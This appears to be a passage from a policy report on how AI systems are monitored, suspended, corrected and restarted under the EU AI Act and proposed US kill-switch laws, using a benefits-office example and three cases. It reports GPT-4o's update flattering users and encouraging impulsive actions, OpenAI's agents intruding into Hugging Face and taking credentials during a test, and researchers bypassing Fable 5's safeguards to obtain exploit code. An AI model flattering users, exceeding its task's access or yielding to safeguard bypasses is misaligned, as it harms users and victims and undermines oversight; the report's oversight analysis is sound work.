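The choice of sample matters as much as its size. Suppose the error rate doubles only among people with irregular incomes, from 12% to 24%. The overall rate rises to just 3.2%, and officials auditing a random sample of 200 decisions would need about nine weeks to catch the increase. If they instead checked 100 claims from people with irregular incomes, with the alarm set the same way, they would catch it in about a week and a half. They can plan such a sample only if they already suspect where errors cluster, so combining it with a random sample makes sense.

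The software company could detect a widespread fault sooner than any single office. If 30 offices used the same software and each sent in the results of 50 checked decisions a week, the company would have 1,500 results a week. A fault that raised the error rate to 5% at every office would almost certainly set off the company's alarm in the first week. This is a strong reason for both the provider and the deployer to monitor the system, though the combined results would be little help in detecting a change in the claims at one office.

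All these calculations assume that the officials know the right answer. Robodebt's income averaging shows that officials could apply the same unlawful rule as the software, in which case they would find no errors. In other uses, the right answer may never be known. A bank, for example, does not learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. In such cases, the developer can compare incoming cases with those it used for testing. Twice as many applicants with irregular incomes would be an early warning, but would not show whether the decisions have got worse.

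### Suspending the system and correcting the fault

Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend the system, which Article 14 makes possible, and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

The Act borrows its meaning of "risk" from EU product law, where the word covers only possible harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The office may have accepted the 2% error rate when it bought the system, so a rise to 5% would probably count as a risk. The alarm could still be due to chance, but the words "reason to consider" and "may" suggest that the office should not wait for certainty. The duty falls on the office rather than on the official with the stop button,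 so the office has to decide who can order a suspension when an audit looks bad.

Article 20 requires the provider to act immediately if it has reason to consider that its system does not comply with the Act. It must make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. It must also tell the deployers, so all 30 offices in the audit example would learn of a fault that one of them had found. If there is a risk, the provider must also investigate the cause with the office that reported the fault and inform the authorities.

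The company can't refuse merely because it hasn't changed the software. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. A system that worked well when the company sold it may therefore break the Act if it has become unreliable because more people have irregular incomes.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident or malfunction counts if it directly or indirectly leads to:

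- a death or serious harm to somebody's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A rise in wrong refusals does not clearly fit this list. It would probably count if the errors discriminated against people with disabilities, for example, or if somebody became seriously ill after losing their income. If the errors only broke national benefits law, the company might have nothing to report under Article 73, but it could still have duties to suspend and correct the system. The Commission published draft guidance on incident reports in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

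The usual deadline for reporting an incident to the authorities is 15 days. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Post Market Monitoring Guide* notes that it falls to 10 days for a death and 2 days for widespread or severe incidents. These periods start when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so they do not speed up detection. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. This protects the evidence and is a reason to suspend a faulty system before repairing it.

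The July amendments changed who receives some of these reports. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now also supervises many systems whose provider also built the underlying model. Under the new Article 75(1a), providers of the high-risk systems among these report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the provider's own country. If the software company were based in Ireland and the benefits office in Spain, the AI Office would inform the Irish authority. The benefits office would still have to inform the Spanish authority under Article 26(5).

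### When a changed system needs a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

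This definition leaves out two of the five kinds of change. If more claimants have irregular incomes, or an agent strays from its task, nobody has changed the system, so there seems to be no modification to assess. Continued learning is exempt as long as it stays within the limits that the provider assessed. An update by the software company counts as a modification if it was unplanned and affects compliance. A supplier's unannounced update to the underlying model seems to count on the same terms, but the software company can hardly assess an update it doesn't know about.

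CERRE points out that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but allows more changes later. The retailer that retrained its system on fresh applications of the same kind could stay within such an assessment. If it also used the system to choose existing employees for promotion, and added software that judged applicants from videos, it would probably need a new one.

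Small updates can also add up to a substantial change. Ten updates that each raised the error rate by 0.3 percentage points would take the benefits system from 2% to 5%, although none might look substantial on its own. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews to check for this. It also recommends keeping routine updates outside the assessment rules, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that recommendation, were among the members that gave support or input to CERRE's series. The periodic reviews are a sensible safeguard, since without them a company could avoid reassessment by making its changes in small steps.

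A new assessment may also not be fully independent. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that providers of most Annex III systems, including those for public benefits, assess their own systems without an outside body. The software company would therefore decide whether its update was substantial and, if so, whether the new version complied. An authority could challenge either conclusion later.

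If the benefits office became the provider by making the substantial modification itself, the original company would have to help it. Under the July amendments, this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The company can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, but a company that sells software for deciding benefit claims could not plausibly say that. CERRE notes that the Act does not appear to require whoever modifies a system to tell the original provider.

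The July amendments also clarify that the exemption for older systems applies to a type and model rather than to each copy. If the company sells one copy before December 2027, it can keep selling that model under the old rules as long as the design does not change. Drift would not end the exemption, because it does not change the design, but a major repair might. This gives companies a reason to leave an ageing design unchanged, although the exemption for benefits software ends in August 2030.

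### What binds the providers of general-purpose models

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep their technical documentation up to date and tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do. The most capable models count as posing "systemic risk", and their providers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

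A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can meet these duties. One of its commitments covers responsibility for risks within the company, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles that a provider must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is a kind of human oversight, but it applies to how the company manages a model's risks, not to what happens to a particular benefit claim.

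Under Article 93(1)(c), which the July amendments did not change, the Commission may also request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply, and Legal 500 reports that its power to fine these providers took effect in August 2026. The power to request these measures is better suited to a lasting problem than to an emergency, because Article 93 doesn't require the provider to have built a switch for this purpose and the Commission may first start a discussion with the provider.

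Smaller changes to a model are mostly a matter for contracts. Article 25(4) requires a model's supplier and the provider of a high-risk system built on it to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Since July 2026 the Act has listed a breach of this duty as grounds for a fine. The article does not mention notice of updates, so the software company should ask for advance notice and for time to test each new version before it replaces the old one.

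### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

American regulators have a more detailed way of letting medical software change. Manufacturers normally need the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a significant change to a device before they sell the new version. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without another application. Guidance for AI devices, which the FDA finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain three parts:

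- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the release of the update;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, both separately and together.

Suppose a manufacturer had such a plan for software that estimates risk before surgery, like the system in CERRE's hospital. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain the software once a year on data from new patients. A new version would pass only if it identified at least 90% of the patients who later had complications, and if its result for each age group was no more than 2 percentage points below the old version's.

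| | Old version | Retrained version | Plan's requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 91% | 93% | At least 90% | Pass |
| Patients over 80 | 88% | 84% | At least 86% | Fail |

The new version does better overall but does not meet the plan's limits. The manufacturer can keep the old version, try the retraining again, or ask the FDA to review a change outside the plan. The plan is valuable because the manufacturer set the limits before it knew the results. If it had set them afterwards, it might have been tempted to cite the better average and overlook the oldest patients.

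The AI Act also allows planned changes. The FDA examines a manufacturer's plan before relying on it, but under the Act a benefits software company would approve its own. The company could still use the same method, for example by specifying that it will not release an update that gets more than 2% of a fixed set of test claims wrong, or more than 12% of the test claims from people with irregular incomes.

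Change control plans cover only changes that the manufacturer makes, so they do not replace monitoring for changes in the patients. In CERRE's example, the update that disturbed the ward system was part of such a plan. The first vendor had followed its plan correctly, but the plan did not cover how another vendor's system used the scores.

### American proposals for a shutdown capacity

The United States has no federal law requiring developers to be able to stop an AI system. Perez notes that an executive order from June 2026 recognises the risks of advanced AI and AI agents but does not specify who may order a halt. State AI laws require reports, assessments or disclosure rather than an ability to stop the system. Several proposals in 2026 would go further, and are described below using ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* and The Indian Express.

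| Proposal | What it would do | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers of the most advanced models able to slow, suspend or shut down a dangerous system; let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown | Introduced in late July with support from both parties; stalled by September |
| AI Emergency Button Act (House) | Require a kill switch for AI systems | Introduced by Republican Tom Kean Jr on 24 September |
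| AI Emergency Button Act (separate bill) | Pursue the same aim | The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track it on 16 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have the national standards institute write standards for controlling AI agents | Introduced on 15 September |
| California executive order | Have an expert panel write an AI safety guide and consider a kill switch | Signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 18 September |

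On 12 November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described kill switch requirements as proposals. The California order sets up a study but does not itself require developers to build anything. Even so, it is a change of direction for Newsom, who in 2024 vetoed a state bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown".

These proposals differ from Article 14 in who would use the stop. Article 14 gives it to the person overseeing a particular high-risk system, such as the benefits official. The AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the model's developer and a federal department, who could stop a model for every customer at once but would know little about what each customer uses the model for.

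In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have not made clear who would order a shutdown, what it would stop and when it would be justified. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that an overused kill switch could do economic damage because so many businesses depend on AI models. Perez proposes a duty to keep a working stop at each place where people can halt an AI agent, rather than a single switch.

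Many organisations also lack a tested way to stop the AI agents they use. ITPro reports that when Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% said their organisation had no such way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in the problem, but the share was well above the 60% its own researchers had forecast.

The AI Kill Switch Act aims at catastrophic harm, so its federal shutdown power would do little about a gradual rise in wrong benefit decisions. The Act might affect the benefits office mainly if the office's software depended on a model that the developer had to shut down. The office should therefore find out which model its software depends on and plan how it would pay people without it.

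## Whether developer duties can take the place of human oversight

Suppose the software company offers to monitor the system for all 30 offices that use it, halt it if it malfunctions, repair it and decide when to restart it. Neither the invented benefits office nor any other would then need to employ an official with a stop button. The offer is worth considering because overseers often know little and notice faults late, and the company already has legal duties to monitor and correct its system.

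### What a developer can do better than an overseer

As the audit example showed, the company can detect a widespread fault sooner than any one office, and it can compare offices with one another. If refusals jump at every office the morning after an update, the update is probably the cause, whereas a jump at a single office is more likely to have a local cause, such as a nearby factory closing.

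The company also understands the system better than the official does. The official may see that refusals have doubled, but the company can run yesterday's claims through the old and new versions and find out which decisions changed. Like the benefits office, most other organisations that use AI can't inspect the model and have to rely on what its provider tells them. Perez contrasts them with airlines, which don't build aircraft but employ engineers who can challenge the manufacturer.

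Most importantly, the company can repair the system it stops. A long halt keeps many people waiting for correct decisions, as in the earlier ten-day example. If a faulty update caused the mistakes, the company could restore the previous version at all 30 offices within a day and avoid nearly all of that waiting. This wouldn't help if the claims had changed, because the old version would make the same mistakes.

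In Perez's incident study, private organisations withdrew systems 76 times, while built-in switches stopped them in real time 32 times. But those withdrawals cover about 6% of the incidents, which is a poor record for a safeguard meant to replace the others.

### What a developer misses

The benefits system might refuse a woman because it counts the money from selling her old car as regular income. Her record looks normal because it doesn't show that the money came from a car, so better monitoring wouldn't help the company find her among thousands of refusals. A caseworker who phoned her could clear up the mistake in minutes.

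*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) describes a similar gap in knowledge with products that let businesses build their own AI agents. With HubSpot's Breeze, for example, the customer chooses whether an agent needs approval before it acts. HubSpot can't anticipate every setting in which customers will use these agents, and customers can't inspect the underlying model.

A developer can collect more data, but people may object. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required 30-day retention of customer data to investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. It admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this policy hurt it with customers. Benefit claimants have more reason to object, since they can't take their claims elsewhere.

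#### Judging its own case

If the company took over oversight, it would also decide whether anything was wrong. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger and finds it in several AI laws and codes. Under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, for instance, a provider must restrict or withdraw a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable, but the provider decides which risks are acceptable. Whoever knows the most about a system usually also has money and a reputation at stake in keeping it running.

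Some invented figures show how this could distort an honest decision. Suppose a one-day halt costs the company €40,000 and costs the offices and claimants another €100,000. A real fault does claimants €400,000 of harm a day, of which the company expects to pay €60,000 in compensation. If we count everybody's losses, a halt is worthwhile once the probability of a fault exceeds 35% (140,000 ÷ 400,000). If the company counts only its own losses, it will wait until it is 67% sure (40,000 ÷ 60,000). The two thresholds would match if the company expected to pay about €114,000, so higher fines or compensation could correct the distortion, though it is difficult to set them at the right level.

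Companies sometimes act against their immediate interest. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's highest threshold for dangerous hacking ability. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, although development continued. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that it had undone part of a model's training in February and frozen some of its training environments in April. Perez notes that Anthropic disclosed neither step at the time. Outsiders can't tell how often a company considered stopping and decided against it.

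#### Copies that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download and run a copy. The developer can stop offering the model on its own servers but can't stop the copies that others have downloaded. Even the "full shutdown" in the California bill that Newsom vetoed covered only the versions under the developer's control. None of the forty instruments that Perez surveyed is addressed to the websites that distribute models.

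Whoever runs a copy therefore has to be able to stop it. One advantage for the benefits office is that nobody else can change or withdraw a downloaded model overnight. But the original developer may not know that the office exists, so it may be unable to warn the office if it discovers a fault.

### How the AI Act divides responsibility

The AI Act gives both the company and the benefits office a part in oversight, so the office can't leave all of it to the company. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines whether this division fits what psychologists know about why overseers fail.

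The Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but the article on deployers' duties doesn't mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier trace this imbalance to the EU's product safety law, which puts most duties on the company that supplies the product. A provider can influence the bias through the screen design and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions. A clearer warning on the screen will not help much if an official has 20 seconds for each case.

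Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will merely add a notice about automation bias to the instructions, which they argue would not be enough because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also think deployers must make overseers aware of the bias as far as the deployers control its causes, since the "competence" and "training" that the Act requires of overseers should be read together with Article 14. That reading is sensible, but the Act does not state this duty explicitly, and legislators could have added it in one sentence.

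Providers and deployers can also shift losses to each other. A provider that fears a fine over automation bias might design the interface so that overseers reject too many results. The deployer would then bear the losses from the extra errors, and some people would have correct decisions about them rejected.

The provider and the overseer may disagree about what counts as an error. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, the provider of a hiring system treats its results as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. An employer interviews 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the result fails the test. The employer may still think the choice was fair, and with groups this small, interviewing one more woman would have met the threshold. EU discrimination law depends heavily on context, so the overseer can't settle the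 matter by applying the provider's threshold. If the provider took over the monitoring, it would be enforcing a definition of fairness that may differ from the law's.

It is also hard to prove afterwards who failed. One wrong decision doesn't establish that an overseer trusted the machine too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check time stamps for approvals made too quickly to involve any thought. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* similarly argues that regulators can check that an organisation has appointed and trained an overseer but can't easily see whether that person can still overrule the system.

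Responsibility can also move away from the people able to act. If the benefits office became the provider by substantially modifying the system, the software company might still run it. Perez points out that the company would then have to help the office mainly with showing that the system complies with the Act. That duty doesn't clearly include helping to stop the system.

### Three cases

The cases below involved two large AI companies. These companies have far more staff and money than most developers, so the cases are weak evidence of how a small software company would perform.

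#### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users. It also fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked useful alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery. The update did well in the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

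The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints from users and concern among AI experts and former executives. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

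An individual user could have stopped using ChatGPT but could not have fixed it for anyone else. As the developer, OpenAI was able to reduce the problem on the day it recognised it and to replace the faulty version without shutting the service down.

But human testers had noticed something first, and they lacked the authority to block the release. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour stop a launch even when the measurements look good. This is stronger human oversight inside the company. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to roll the model back quickly, since the people complaining were its own users. The benefits company's customers are the offices, so a wrongly refused claimant has much less influence over it. The rollback also did not help anyone who had already acted on the model's encouragement.

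#### Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

The US government learned of their report. Anthropic received the order to cut off foreign nationals at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and withdrew both models from everyone as a result. Perez cites a news report that it had 90 minutes to do so.

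Anthropic would not have withdrawn the models by itself. It considered the bypass minor, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of models with downloadable weights. If these tests are right, the order disrupted a service for hundreds of millions of people and took little away from attackers. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of something worse.

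During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for selected American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce.

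The government's order kept the company from judging its own case, but outsiders could not examine the government's judgment. A scale agreed in advance might help with both problems. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a bypass by how much ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. However, the companies would still be helping to write the rules for stopping their own products.

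#### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026. OpenAI was both the developer and the user of the agents, but Hugging Face detected the attack.

Fortune (2026) reports that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. They still gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI and found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

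Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and made it public on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. By then 12 days had passed since the attack began.

The company running a system may not be the first to notice when it misbehaves, though a benefits office might reasonably assume it will be. OpenAI needed the victim's help even though it had built these models and was running the test.

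Outside investigators also improved the public's understanding of what had happened. Early accounts described a single system straying from its task. Perez notes that later reports, one by OpenAI and another by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, described hundreds of agents instead.

| | GPT-4o | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Some OpenAI testers, then users and OpenAI's monitoring | Amazon researchers | Hugging Face |
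| Who decided to stop it | OpenAI | The US government | Hugging Face |
| Who carried out the stop | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hugging Face, on its own systems |
| How long the stop took | About five days from the start of the release | The day of the order, three days after release | About four days from the start of the attack |
| What happened next | The old version stayed in use | Fable 5 returned worldwide 19 days after the order | OpenAI identified its agents 12 days after the attack began |

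### How much developers disclose

Outsiders can check a developer's work only if they know what the developer has done. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 widely used AI agents, as of the end of 2025. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. More than half of the 240 entries on safety were blank.

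The researchers also found that developers had documented a way for users to pause or stop 20 agents. Four others could act on their own but had no documented way to stop them. With some business products, the customer could only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, which would be of little use to an office that wanted to halt one faulty task.

A developer with a blank entry may still have run tests. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The AI Agent Index website still showed the 2025 edition in June 2026, and disclosure may have improved since.

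Large AI companies disclosed the most, and Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories. Among agents for businesses, 66% of the safety entries were blank, compared with 44% for chat products. An office that buys specialised software may therefore know less about its safety than the public knows about the safety of a well-known chatbot.

Nearly all the agents depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Good monitoring by these companies could protect users of many products, but a fault or forced withdrawal at one of them could interrupt many products at once.

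### Rules that connect developers with outsiders

Developer duties would be more reliable if other people could also trigger a stop, see the evidence and help decide on the restart. Perez proposes rules for each.

#### Working stops at several points

Every party that controls a point where people can halt an AI agent would have to keep a working stop there and use it when ordered. These parties include the model's developer, the organisation using the agent and the companies that run the servers. They would have to agree on a joint plan before anyone put the agent into use.

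The response to the Conficker worm, malicious software that spread from November 2008, shows why Perez wants this to be a legal duty. Security companies, internet providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together to contain it, but nobody could compel them. One participant later said that members would have quit if the group had tried to force them to do anything. The AI Act requires written agreements between a provider and its suppliers, but these don't have to cover their duties to each other during a shutdown.

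Adding more stop controls also creates more ways to interrupt a system that is working properly. Perez would require a check that each command is genuine and comes from someone with the authority to give it, with the agent unable to interfere. In the benefits example, the official could stop the system at her own office, and the company could stop it everywhere. Neither would need the other's agreement, and a mistaken stop by the official would affect only her office.

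Perez wants public authorities to be able to order companies that run servers or other infrastructure to interrupt particular AI activity in emergencies. Each order would have to give reasons, set conditions for resuming the activity and expire soon unless renewed, and the people affected could have it reviewed promptly. The order against Fable 5 would probably not have met these requirements, because it gave no details of the government's concern. The power would be most useful against an agent whose developer was slow to act or unknown, as at Hugging Face, if someone could identify the servers it was using.

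#### Access to the evidence

Perez would give deployers the provider's testing and validation procedures, which the provider already has to document for the authorities. At present, a deployer that finds a serious incident must inform the provider before the authority. Perez would have the deployer inform both at the same time. If a deployer had credible evidence that a system should be stopped, the authority would have to evaluate that evidence and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

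These modest changes would help the benefits office most if the company disagreed with the office's audit. The office could compare its own error rate with the company's test results, and the authority would have to answer the office's report. The changes would do less for an office that ran no audit.

Perez also wants outside evaluators to have an enforceable right to inspect models and tests and to challenge a developer's findings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has similarly proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, but only voluntarily. Evaluators with such access might have supported the testers who doubted the GPT-4o update, although the same good test results could also have reassured the evaluators. Perez leaves open how to keep evaluators independent,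 which matters a great deal if developers choose or pay them.

#### Conditions for restarting

No AI law in Perez's survey sets conditions for a restart, so Anthropic and the government had to work them out for Fable 5 while customers waited. They settled on a reasonable sequence of a repair, a test and then access in stages.

The benefits office and the company could agree beforehand on conditions for restarting the system. For instance, the company would have to identify the cause of the fault, and the repaired version would have to decide at least 98% of a fixed set of test claims correctly. Caseworkers would then check a sample of the claims on hold before the office let the system decide the rest. Somebody outside the company should confirm the result within a day or two, since more people are left waiting each day the system is stopped.

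Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to provide a minimum service while their AI is off. A benefits office has at least as strong a reason to do so, and the safe state described earlier could be its minimum. This duty has to fall on the office, because the software company doesn't have the money or the legal power to pay benefits.

### What developer duties add to a stop and to human review

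The benefits office should accept the company's offer to monitor and repair the system, but it should keep its caseworkers and its own power to stop the system. The company can reduce wrong decisions at every office, and Perez's proposals would make it harder for the company to ignore a fault. But a claimant who has already been wrongly refused benefits would still need somebody to look at her case.

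| End of oversight | Stop | Human review of cases | Developer duties | What developer duties leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting single errors | Holds back later errors but corrects none | Corrects the errors that reviewers find | Remove a shared cause for every user | The office has to reopen each wrong decision |
| Protecting the person affected | Protects people whose cases come later | Lets a caseworker hear facts missing from the file | Make harm less likely for everyone | The office has to deal with one person's urgent need |
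| Giving reasons | Gives none | Lets a caseworker explain a decision and change it | Supply information about how the system works | The office has to explain the individual decision |
| Keeping somebody answerable | Makes the overseer answer for stopping or not stopping | Makes reviewers answer for the cases they decide | Make the developer answer for design, monitoring and repair | The office answers for how it uses the system, and outsiders have to check the developer |
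| Keeping the system to its purpose | Works only if the overseer may question the purpose | May reveal a bad rule, but reviewers may have to apply it too | Keep the system working as intended | Courts and public authorities have to decide whether the purpose and rules are lawful |
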